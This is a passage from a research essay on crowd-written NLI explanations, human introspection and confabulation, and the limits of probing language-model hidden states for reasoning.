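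Some variation comes from mistakes. Jiang and colleagues found six responses in which the annotator had misread a sentence. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, devised a way to catch such errors. Four annotators labelled 500 MultiNLI items and wrote 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

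In one item, the premise is that the price of newspaper preprints might be "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled this a contradiction, explaining that the premise gives the price as 5 or 6 cents, not $5. On the second look, that annotator rejected the explanation, presumably because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest. Two of the other annotators accepted it.

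Annotators stood by 88.6% of their own explanations. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues dropped the rest, agreement on the labels rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It reached 0.69 when they instead kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators had accepted. Much of the disagreement was therefore error. But even after annotators had reviewed one another's explanations, the items had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels each. This average would be lower for a random sample, because the researchers drew their items from a set on which annotators had already disagreed.

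### The same reason for different labels

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, applied the *LiTEx* categories to LiveNLI and VariErr to see how reasons and labels go together when people choose both. Some people gave the same reason for different labels. In one item, the hypothesis is that an author's hunches about managing agencies "weren't realistic". A LiveNLI annotator chose neutral because the premise doesn't say whether the hunches were realistic. Another chose contradiction and explained, "It wasn't stated that the hunches were not realistic." Both relied on what the premise leaves out. Contradiction looks like a mistake here, since NLI's rules call for neutral when the premise doesn't mention a detail.

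The paper's figures set a minimum for how often annotators who disagree on the label share a reasoning category. When two of four annotators choose one label and two choose another, two of the six possible pairs agree on the label and four disagree. On such items in VariErr, an average of 56% of the six pairs shared a category, or 3.36 pairs per item. Even if both pairs who agreed on the label always shared a category, the remaining 1.36 must come from the four pairs who disagreed, which is 34% of them. The same calculation for LiveNLI gives 40%. The true rates are probably higher, though people who share a category don't always share a reason.

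Hong and colleagues found that two people whose explanations fall into the same category are likely to choose the same label, and that a shared label predicts a shared category less well. They conclude that people differ more in how they reason than in how they turn a reason into a label. This result partly follows from how the categories are defined, since an explanation that points to something missing from the premise will nearly always go with "neutral".

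Word overlap between explanations was a poor indicator of whether annotators agreed on the label. In VariErr, two explanations of the same item shared 11.5% of their word pairs when all four annotators agreed on the label and 8.5% when they split evenly. In LiveNLI, overlap was slightly higher on the evenly split items, at 10.7% against 10.3%.

Individual annotators also favored different kinds of explanation. Hong and colleagues compared four LiveNLI annotators. One relied on inferential knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% and 16%. They worked largely on the same items, so the difference comes mostly from the annotators.

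### Do groups of people highlight different words?

If individuals differ this much, groups might differ too. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) looked for group differences in highlights. They used two datasets of reviews to be classified as positive or negative, and the everyday-knowledge questions from CoS-E, but no NLI data. Their 744 annotators came from six groups, formed by combining two age bands (under 36 and over 37) with three ethnicities (Black, Latino and White). Each person answered about ten items and highlighted the words that supported their own answer. Every item got one response from each group.

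The researchers compared highlights only on the 522 items where all six groups gave the same answer. Young Black annotators' highlights matched those of other groups least, especially on the reviews, while White annotators' highlights matched best.

They then compared the annotators' highlights with the words that seemed to influence 16 language models' predictions most. The match averaged 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they used one of their two methods for finding those words. The gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. On the reviews, models mostly matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, although young White annotators were an exception in one dataset. The groups hardly differed on CoS-E.

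The gap of 0.054 is about a fifth of the average match, which would matter if it were reliable. But the highest of six scores will exceed the lowest even if the groups don't really differ. Each group also had only one person per item, so personal habits like those in LiveNLI could look like group differences. Testing 16 models doesn't help much with either problem, because the researchers compared all of them with the same highlights. The study is a good reason to record who writes explanations, but it doesn't show that the backgrounds of e-SNLI's workers shaped the corpus.

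### Is there a shared core?

One could argue that most of this variation is superficial and that people share a core of reasons a model could learn. VariErr is the best test of this because its annotators judged each other's reasons. Even though the items were unusually divisive, 82.8% of the explanations were accepted by at least two of the other three annotators.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalysed these judgments and estimated that a typical explanation had about a 90% chance of acceptance. The estimate is imprecise because there were only four judges, and its confidence interval runs from roughly 76% to 97%. Who had written the explanation made little difference to its chance of acceptance.

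Chew and colleagues nevertheless conclude that VariErr is better understood as several consistent individual viewpoints than as one shared truth. In their model, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items, and 0.23 for particular pairings of writer and judge. This evidence seems too weak for the conclusion, because one judge may be stricter than another without reasoning differently. The pairing effect is better evidence, since it shows that some people find each other's reasons especially convincing, but it was much smaller.

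People mostly recognise each other's reasons as good ones, but they wouldn't necessarily have given those reasons themselves. When all four annotators in the *Agree, Disagree, Explain* comparison chose the same label, two explanations of an item shared a category 76% of the time in VariErr and 62% in LiveNLI. Chance agreement, based on how often each annotator used each category, would be only about 23% and 19%. The item clearly affects which types of reason people give, but two people who agreed on the label still gave different types 24% of the time in VariErr and 38% in LiveNLI.

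The reply is therefore about half right. People seem to share a standard for what counts as a good reason, and a model might learn it. But for many items, people would not all give the same explanation.

### Learning from one explanation per item

Each item in e-SNLI's training set has only one explanation, and training penalises any other sentence, however good its reason. If the coconut pair had been a training item with only the explanation about standing outside, training would have rewarded the learner for a sentence that doesn't explain the label and penalised it for the reason the other two workers gave.

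The language models in these studies varied their reasons less than people do, which limits their use as a cheap source of extra explanations. Jiang and colleagues found that explanations from GPT-3, a 2020 model, were less varied than the human ones. *LiTEx* placed explanations on a two-dimensional map of meaning and drew a boundary around those that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had written for each item. The boundary enclosed at least one human explanation for 22% of items. Giving the model the eight categories with examples raised this to 56%, but the boundary enclosed *all* the human explanations for only 11%. These figures are rough because a flat map distorts distances between meanings, and newer models may do better.

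Without extra explanations of each item, a learner can still learn that several kinds of reason are acceptable, because different workers explained similar pairs. It learns how often each kind occurs in the corpus, which depends on who wrote the explanations. If most of them came from people like the LiveNLI annotator who used inferential knowledge 54% of the time, the learner would be biased towards that kind of reason too. When it has to produce a single sentence, it will tend to give the most common kind of reason, even for items that many people would have explained differently.

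## Psychological experiments on reported reasons, and other measures of reasoning

Even if every worker had given the same reason for a label, that reason might not be why any of them would have chosen it. Psychologists have tested this by influencing people's judgements and then asking them for an explanation. Because the experimenters know one real cause, they can check whether the explanation mentions it.

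### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe several such experiments. In one, which they presented as a consumer survey, they showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

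In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such prompts, learning the related pair raised the share of students who gave the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. Nearly all of them could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason, instead saying things like "My mother uses Tide."

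Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older puzzle, closer to reasoning, by the psychologist Norman Maier. People had to get hold of two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically solved the puzzle within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint afterwards. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of these people said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

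Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain a judgement by working out what would plausibly have caused it, not by observing their own thinking. In one supporting experiment, students read a scene from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description didn't detectably change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of the students who had read it said it increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect. Both groups probably relied on a general idea of what moves readers.

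The explanations are therefore not lies. In a later review, *Self-Knowledge*, Wilson and Dunn argue that people fail to know themselves more often because much of the mind is inaccessible to consciousness than because they suppress unwelcome thoughts. On this account, people can still be right about their reasons when the real cause is also a plausible one. This is probably common in NLI, where the words that determine the label are usually the obvious ones to mention. But a worker who had relied on something else might well have written the same explanation.

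These experiments have limits. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they admit their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. The stockings study also can't identify which shoppers were influenced by position, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics are mistaken about what introspection should reveal in this case. A shopper who says that one pair looked finer may be accurately reporting a thought, even if the position of the stockings caused it.

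Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, devised a way to detect when an individual gives false reasons. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps immediately and at most 26% in total. When they didn't notice, they generally explained a choice they hadn't made.

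Some of these explanations mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Others fitted only the face the participant had originally picked, so they still reflected the real choice. Raters who didn't know which trials involved a swap scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty, and their scores did not differ between swapped and real choices. If the same is true of e-SNLI, nobody can tell just by reading an explanation whether it reports the worker's own thinking.

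People miss swaps at different rates in different experiments. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014) had 88 people rate faces on a ten-point scale, then altered three of each person's ratings by three points. Participants missed nearly 41% of the changes. When they later recalled their original ratings, they gave the altered number in only 3% of trials. Apparently, people can go along with a false record of their judgement long enough to explain it without adopting it as their own.

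### Justifying an answer that someone else supplied

Choices between stockings or faces have no correct answer, whereas NLI items usually do. In *Rationalisation in a reasoning task*, Evans and Wason (1976) gave separate groups of participants different solutions to a reasoning problem, told each group that its solution was correct, and asked for a justification. People tended to find reasons for whichever solution they got and were generally very confident in those reasons.

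Wason's best-known puzzle, the selection task, illustrates how easy this can be. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule.

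Someone told that the answer was A and 4 could give the reasonable-sounding explanation that the rule is about vowels and even numbers, so those are the cards to check. But turning over the 4 is pointless because the rule allows a consonant on the back.

e-SNLI's workers, who also had to justify an answer they were given, were in much the same position as Evans and Wason's participants. An explanation in the corpus is therefore no evidence that its writer would have chosen that label. For the headphones item, whose SNLI label most later annotators rejected, a worker could have written a confident explanation without believing the label. Tan makes the general point that people can explain incorrect labels too, and sees this as a reason not to treat explanations as ground truth.

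The parallel isn't exact, because most SNLI labels are what people would choose anyway, and NLI is easy enough that many workers probably saw why the label was right before they started writing. Tan also distinguishes reporting one's own mental process from applying a shared standard, such as whether one sentence entails another. An e-SNLI explanation can be good by the shared standard even if it is useless as a report of the worker's thinking. Researchers could measure how far the parallel holds by giving new workers e-SNLI's instructions with some deliberately wrong labels and counting how many justify those labels without complaint.

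People who find the right answer themselves can't always justify it. *Adieu Bias*, a study of training in reasoning, asked French speakers to explain their answers to problems that had a tempting wrong answer. Trained participants gave a correct justification for 62% of their correct answers. The study warns that even these justifications don't show whether someone reached the answer by intuition or by deliberation. Participants could also say that they had guessed or followed a gut feeling. Camburu and colleagues describe no such option for e-SNLI's workers, so anyone who just saw that the label was right still had to come up with a reason.

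### Thinking aloud

In these studies, people gave their reasons after the judgement. The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report their thoughts more reliably during a task than afterwards. Their account, which *Understanding learning within a commercial video game* (2015) summarises, relies on working memory, the limited store of information a person is using at a given moment. Reasoning that passes through working memory can take verbal form there, so someone who thinks aloud only has to voice it, rather than remember or reconstruct it later.

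Asking people for reasons can alter the process that researchers want to observe. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) pooled 94 studies and found no evidence that thinking aloud changed people's performance, but asking people to *explain* what they were doing did change it, generally for the better.

Think-aloud studies used to be small because researchers had to code every transcript by hand. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated the coding in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*. Their participants played the Game of 24, in which players add, subtract, multiply and divide four numbers to make 24. Of the 700 people recruited, 640 thought aloud and 60 were given no instruction to speak. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems.

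A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a graph in which each point is a set of available numbers and each line is an operation the person considered. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Someone might say, "Four times three is twelve, plus two is fourteen, no. One plus two plus three is six, times four is twenty-four." The graph records both attempts. If the person had only explained the answer afterwards, they would probably have left out the failed attempt.

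Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts by hand. All seven language models they tested agreed less with the human coders than the two coders agreed with each other, although the best models came fairly close. The hand coding took 8 hours and 15 minutes. At that pace, coding all 4,947 usable trials would have taken 816 hours. The model they chose finished in under two hours and cost $74.

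Thinking aloud had at most a small effect on success. People solved 49% of problems when thinking aloud and 53% when not, a difference that could be due to chance. They took longer when thinking aloud, averaging 125 seconds instead of 118. But the same problems were hard in both conditions, which suggests that people reasoned in much the same way.

The graphs also show causes of failure that an explanation of the final answer would leave out. People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Of those who failed a division problem, 47% had never tried dividing. An explanation corpus like e-SNLI has no comparable data, because its workers never had to search for the answer.

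One could collect think-aloud data for NLI, but it might not contain much. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of their 6,400 trials because the participant said nothing relevant, even though the task took minutes and software prompted people to keep talking. Most NLI items take far less effort. Nisbett and Wilson cite George Miller's example of asking people for their mother's maiden name and then asking how they came up with it. People can usually say only that it came to them. Similarly, someone who sees at once that a man holding a stick isn't empty-handed may have nothing more to report.

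### Reasons as arguments

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that reasoning evolved mainly for communication. In their account, people produce reasons to persuade others and evaluate reasons to avoid being misled. This could explain why people give reasons fluently even if they don't observe their own inferences.

In their theory, an inference is a mental process that produces a conclusion, and people are aware only of the conclusion. An argument is a set of statements, some of which are presented as reasons for another. The steps of the argument don't have to match the steps of the inference. Seeing that the adult with the stick isn't empty-handed is an inference, and "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed" is an argument for the same conclusion.

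The selection task shows that people's explanations for their answers can differ from how they reached them. People choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other." They tend to choose the cards the rule mentions, the vowel and the even number, which is the wrong answer. If the rule instead says that a card with a vowel can't have an even number on the other side, they still tend to choose those two cards, which are now correct. Mercier and Sperber take this to mean that intuition draws attention to the cards the rule mentions, and that people then look for reasons to support their choice. With the second rule, someone could therefore give a flawless explanation of a correct answer without having used that reasoning to find it.

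Mercier and Sperber also note that about 10% of people solve the standard version alone, while success rises to about 80% in groups. Transcripts show that most group members change their minds only after someone convinces them they were wrong.

If this theory is right, an explanation corpus mostly records what its writers expected readers to accept. The writers would also have had little incentive to give more thorough arguments. Mercier and Sperber attribute the superficial arguments in many experiments to the lack of any challenge from the experimenter. e-SNLI's web form checked explanations for length and copying, but gave workers no counterarguments to answer. Workers also had no reason to mention considerations against the label.

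The theory also fits the VariErr results, in which annotators accepted most of each other's explanations but often wouldn't have given the same ones. Mercier and Sperber hold that people are more objective when they evaluate arguments than when they produce them. One way to collect better explanations may therefore be to have a second worker try to rebut each one and let the first worker revise it.

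Other psychologists and philosophers have disputed parts of the theory. In *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (2011), Evans agrees that people often construct arguments for intuitive answers, but says that reasoning has since come to support reflective thought and decisions too. In a commentary printed with the original article, Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran note that groups are good at finding the truth. If reasoning were for persuasion, one would expect people in groups to get better at defending the views they already held. In another commentary, Harrell argues that people without training are generally poor at producing and evaluating arguments. If so, there is reason to doubt crowd workers' judgments of explanations as well as the explanations they write.

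For e-SNLI, the distinction between reaching a conclusion and arguing for it matters more than how reasoning evolved. Evans accepts that people often reach a conclusion first and argue for it afterwards. e-SNLI's workers had to argue for a conclusion whether or not they had reached it themselves.

### Measures that need no written reasons

Researchers can also study human reasoning without asking for reasons, for example by looking at people's mistakes. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* reports that only five of the first 128 students to try the selection task got it right. About 46% chose the cards A and 4, and 33% chose A alone. A model that reasons as people do should make similar mistakes under similar conditions.

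The subject matter of a problem is one such condition. In an experiment that Mercier and Sperber cite, the rule stated a stereotype about a group. More than half of the participants found the right cards when the rule was a negative stereotype about their own group, compared with fewer than 20% in every other condition. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) found that models' answers also depend on both a problem's subject matter and its logical form.

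Famous puzzles and their solutions may be in models' training data. Researchers can reduce this problem by changing the wording. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026), for instance, used a modified selection task to compare models' biases in English, Hebrew and Russian.

Response time is another measure, since people usually take longer over problems that demand more thought. For reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working before answering, researchers can count the tokens in that working. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that these counts predict human response times. Within a task, the models wrote more on the items that took people longer, and they also wrote more on the tasks that took people longer overall. According to *Thinking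 effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), the work covered seven tasks, and the result held for DeepSeek-R1 and five other models.

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) found a similar pattern when people and six models judged pairs of posts containing slurs in content-moderation dilemmas. Across the 28 combinations of slurs, the models' median token counts correlated with people's median response times at 0.83 to 0.93, depending on the model. Taking medians removes most of the variation between individual judgements, so the correlation for single judgements would be lower.

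Some critics doubt that these correlations show any similarity between the algorithms that brains and models use, and *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* likewise states that the finding is not a claim about mechanism. A hard problem requires more steps under many different methods, so two reasoners could find the same problems hard while solving them in quite different ways.

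Another criticism is that the length of a model's written working may not measure its effort. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computational cost. De Varda and colleagues replied to one critic that the written working doesn't have to be faithful to account for the cost of human thinking. This is an advantage over e-SNLI's approach, because the measure depends only on the text's length, not on whether its content is true. But that length may no longer match the cost of human thinking when people give up. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) notes this difference in its title.

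Eye movements give more detail about what people consider. In *Inspection times and the selection task*, Ball, Gale and colleagues (2003) used eye tracking to test Evans's prediction that people would look longer at the cards they select, because they spend that time justifying their choice. *Relevance and rationalisation in the Wason selection task*, a thesis reporting further experiments, found the effect reliable but always small.

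A language model has no gaze, so comparing it with eye-tracking data requires a substitute, such as how much each card affects the model's answer. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared the words that influenced models with the words that people highlighted, and one could repeat this with eye-tracking data in place of the highlights. The result would depend heavily on how one measures a word's influence, because different methods can give different answers.

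Researchers can also compare models with brain activity. In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compared a reasoning model and several other kinds of AI system with people's behaviour in games and with recordings of their brains as they played.

### One puzzle, two models

These measures can give different results for which of two models reasons more like people. Suppose we give two imaginary models, X and Y, three increasingly difficult versions of the selection task. In the table, the human card choices come from Wason's students on the standard version, and all the other figures are invented.

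| Measure | People | Model X | Model Y | Closer to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards chosen in the standard version | A and 4: 46%; A alone: 33%; A and 7: 4% | A and 4: 60%; A alone: 30%; A and 7: 10% | A and 7: 100% | X |
| Effort on the three versions | 20, 40 and 60 seconds | About 300 tokens each time | 200, 400 and 700 tokens | Y |
| Justification after being told that the answer is A and 7 | "A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule" | The same | The same | Neither |

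We can score the card choices by taking the smaller of the human and model percentages for each answer and adding them up. Model X gets 46 + 30 + 4 = 80%, while Model Y gets 4%. Model Y matches people better on effort, because it writes more on the versions that take people longer, while Model X writes about the same amount every time.

We can't tell the models apart by their justifications, because we gave both of them the answer, as Camburu and colleagues did with their workers. If we asked people and models to explain their *own* answers, Model X would probably match people better, since it would often be explaining the same mistake. So even the models' ranking on written explanations depends on how researchers collect them.

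MacAvoy and Cheng's suggestion that models "may not be fully aligned with human reasoning" could therefore mean several things, but their probe compared the models only with e-SNLI's written justifications. A model's result on that comparison does not show whether it makes the same mistakes as people or has difficulty with the same problems.

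## Theory: what a probe trained on explanations can learn

Whether MacAvoy and Cheng's probe can reveal anything about the reasoning inside DeBERTa depends on what the probe's training rewards, which we can work out without an experiment.

### What training rewards

Let X be a sentence pair, Y its label and E the explanation that a crowd worker wrote for it. The model under study computes hidden states H = f(X), where f is a fixed function. The probe q takes H as input and assigns a probability to every possible explanation. Training adjusts q to minimize the average of −log q(E | H).

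Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, split this kind of loss into two parts:

average loss = entropy(E | H) + average KL(p ‖ q)

The entropy is the uncertainty about the explanation E that remains even after using all the information in the hidden states H. It isn't zero, because people write different explanations for the same item. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the probe's probabilities q are from p, the frequencies with which workers write each explanation for inputs with those hidden states. It is zero when q and p match and positive otherwise. Training the probe can't change the entropy, so the best possible probe has q(E | H) = p(E | H).

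How the model reached its answer plays no part in this target. Workers saw the sentence pair and the label, but never the hidden states. For particular hidden states *h*, the target is therefore

p(E | H = *h*) = Σ p(*x* | H = *h*) · p(E | *x*)

where the sum runs over all inputs *x* that the model maps to *h*, and p(E | *x*) includes the influence of the label Y that workers saw. The model affects the target only by determining which inputs share the same hidden states. If every input has its own, the target is simply what workers write about that input.

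Suppose 70% of workers would give reason A for an item and 30% would give reason B, but the model used only reason A. A probe that predicts 70% and 30% has an average loss of 0.88 bits. A probe that assigns 90% to reason A is closer to the truth about the model, but its loss is 1.10 bits. A probe that assigns 100% to reason A has infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to a reason that some workers give.

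### Most of the loss comes from wording

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. NLI has three labels, so a label carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Explanations carry far more. At the perplexity of 10.58 that Camburu and colleagues reported for their self-explaining model, a 12-token explanation costs

12 × log₂ 10.58 ≈ 12 × 3.40 ≈ 41 bits.

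The model received a label before it began writing, so these 41 bits come on top of the label. Choosing one of the eight *LiTEx* categories for the type of reason takes at most 3 of them. The label and the type of reason together make up at most 4.6 of about 42 bits, or 11%. The rest specify which people and objects to mention, which a probe can often copy from the sentence pair, and how to phrase the explanation.

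The worker's explanation of the stick pair makes sense only with the word "not". A probe that gives "not" a probability of 99% at that point, instead of 50%, lowers its loss on that word by just under 1 bit. If the probe learns that workers tend to use the word "implies" and raises its probability from 1% to 20%, it lowers its loss on that word by 4.3 bits. A large improvement in loss can therefore come entirely from imitating the workers' style.

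When Camburu and colleagues trained a model to produce labels and explanations together, the explanation loss was so much larger than the label loss that they gave the two different weights.

### Two limits on what hidden states can show

The mutual information between E and H is the amount by which knowing H reduces uncertainty about E:

I(E; H) = entropy(E) − entropy(E | H)

The model computes its hidden states H from the sentence pair X alone. By the data-processing inequality, I(E; H) ≤ I(E; X), so the hidden states can't contain more information about the explanation E than the sentence pair does. A good enough reader could therefore find in the sentence pair anything a probe finds about the explanation in the hidden states.

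The other limit applies if no two inputs produce the same hidden states. We can then, in principle, recover X from H, so the inequality also holds in the other direction and I(E; H) = I(E; X). Pimentel and colleagues proved this for the language model BERT, assuming that its hidden states are always unique. A strong enough probe can then reconstruct the words from H and compute an explanation itself, even if the model never used that reasoning. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a perfect probe would teach us only about language, not about the model's representations.

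Their assumption now has better support. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that under mild conditions, different inputs almost surely give different hidden states in decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. In billions of comparisons across six models, they found no two inputs with matching states. They also recovered exact input texts from hidden states by trying tokens at each position until the states matched.

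The proof also covers untrained networks. A network with random weights therefore contains exactly as much information about e-SNLI's explanations as the same network after training, although the untrained network can't do NLI at all. This means we can't tell whether a model reasons from the total amount of information it contains.

The proof doesn't cover MacAvoy and Cheng's set-up, because DeBERTa isn't a decoder-only model and they averaged its hidden states over all the words. Two different inputs are still unlikely to have exactly the same average, but recovering the words from an average could be very hard. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that even with a separate state for each position, where only one input fits, finding that input efficiently is difficult.

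Real probes can fall well short of the theoretical maximum. Pimentel and colleagues estimated how much information BERT contains about parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. BERT's states can't contain less than fastText's vectors, because they also identify the word. Yet the estimate for BERT was lower in six of the eleven. The researchers attribute these impossible results to the difficulty of training good probes on limited data. An explanation probe could fall short for the same reason.

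MacAvoy and Cheng compared their results with those of a probe that received random numbers instead of hidden states. Random numbers contain no information about the sentence pair, so a better result shows only that DeBERTa's states contain some information about the input. A probe trained on the input words, or on the states of an untrained network, would have been a more demanding comparison.

### Two classifiers, one explanation

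Imagine two NLI models. Model A uses the "sleeping" shortcut and answers "contradiction" whenever that word appears in the hypothesis. Model B checks whether the premise and hypothesis could describe the same scene. Both also keep a copy of the input words in their hidden states. Given the premise "A man is riding a bicycle" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", both answer "contradiction". A crowd worker explains, "A man cannot sleep while riding a bicycle."

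Since both models preserve the input, the best possible probe for either one predicts what workers write about this pair. It will produce the sentence about the bicycle from either model's hidden states, with the same loss. That sentence is a fair description of Model B's reasoning but not of Model A's.

If we change the premise to "A man is asleep on a sofa", Model B switches to "entailment" but Model A still answers "contradiction". Workers would explain why this pair is an entailment, so the best probe for Model A will too, even though Model A didn't give that answer. We can tell the models apart by changing the input and comparing their answers, but not by reading the probe's explanations.

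A model can also reason well and get a bad score. Suppose Model C handles the stick pair by counting the objects in each person's hands. It finds one in the premise and none in the hypothesis, and answers "contradiction" because one isn't zero. An accurate report of this would be "One object is more than none." That sentence shares no pair of neighbouring words with the worker's explanation, and a probe that gave it a high probability would give the worker's sentence a very low one.

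A small probe might do badly on Model C because the count is easy to read from its hidden states but the idea of using hands is not. A very powerful probe would reconstruct the words and write the worker's sentence anyway. So Model C's score depends on the probe, even though its reasoning is equally valid in both cases.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A small probe might be better at distinguishing Models A and B, because Model B has already computed that the sentences conflict and a small probe can't easily compute this itself. This is one argument for keeping probes simple, but researchers then need a way to check that a probe is simple enough.

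*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed such a check. Its control task for a part-of-speech probe gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. These tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

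The experiment used ELMo, a 2018 language model. A linear probe, which only computes weighted sums of the numbers in H, got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the larger one could memorise almost any set of tags. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by just 0.1 points.

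Pimentel and colleagues disagree with this approach. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They recommend the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information in H. The disagreement is mostly about the purpose of probing. A stronger probe is better for measuring how much information H contains, but it can obscure what the model has already computed, because the probe may do the remaining computation itself.

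Selectivity can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that scored 74.48% on a random-tag task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper had suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. The hidden states also contribute by making words easy or hard to identify.

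MacAvoy and Cheng cite Hewitt and Liang to support using an LSTM (a network that processes a sequence step by step) as their probe. But Hewitt and Liang's probes were linear, bilinear or simple multi-layer networks, and MacAvoy and Cheng didn't run a control task of their own.

A useful control for explanations would have to deal with label leakage. One could shuffle the explanations among items with the same label, train an identical probe on the shuffled explanations and compare the losses. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for a different shortcut. Its probes could have succeeded just by detecting each hidden state's position in the chain of reasoning, so the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their shuffled controls.

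An explanation probe that beat its shuffled control would have learned something about individual items beyond their labels, but that could still be just the words of the input. The best probe for Model A would easily beat its control, since its sentence about the bicycle fits that item and few others.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an example about encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. For anyone else it is useless. They therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer is able to use:

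I_V(H → E) = (lowest loss in V without H) − (lowest loss in V with H)

If V includes every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V includes only small probes, it is the information that a small probe can use.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation, as it does when someone decrypts a message. The hidden states H can therefore be more useful to a small probe than the original sentence pair X, which gives researchers a reason to probe H even if it contains nothing that isn't in X. For example, a small probe might fail to connect "stick" with "empty-handed" from the words alone, but succeed with a layer in which the model has already connected them.

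*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a way to measure how much usable information the hidden states add to a baseline. Researchers train one probe on the baseline, such as the input's word vectors, with zeros in place of the hidden states. They train another on the same baseline with the hidden states included. In an invented example, if the first probe needs 38 bits to encode an average explanation and the second needs 33, the hidden states add 5 bits of usable information.

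Some of those 5 bits could still come from the label. *REV* (2022) uses the same kind of subtraction to score written explanations by how much they add beyond restating the label. The baseline for an explanation probe could likewise include both the words and the model's label. Copying words or choosing the right template would then add little to the probe's score.

The result still depends on V, so probes of two different sizes could rank the same models differently. Xu and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition requires researchers to state their choice of V.

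A more serious problem is that a small probe may be able to use information that the model doesn't use. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained NLI models on sentence pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense couldn't help predict the label. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences from these models' representations with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for models trained on ordinary pairs.

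Much of the information about tense came from word vectors pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%. DeBERTa had much more pretraining than these models. Because of that pretraining, a small probe might find a connection between sticks and hands in DeBERTa's hidden states even if the model uses a shortcut to label the pair.

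### Translating the model or simulating a person

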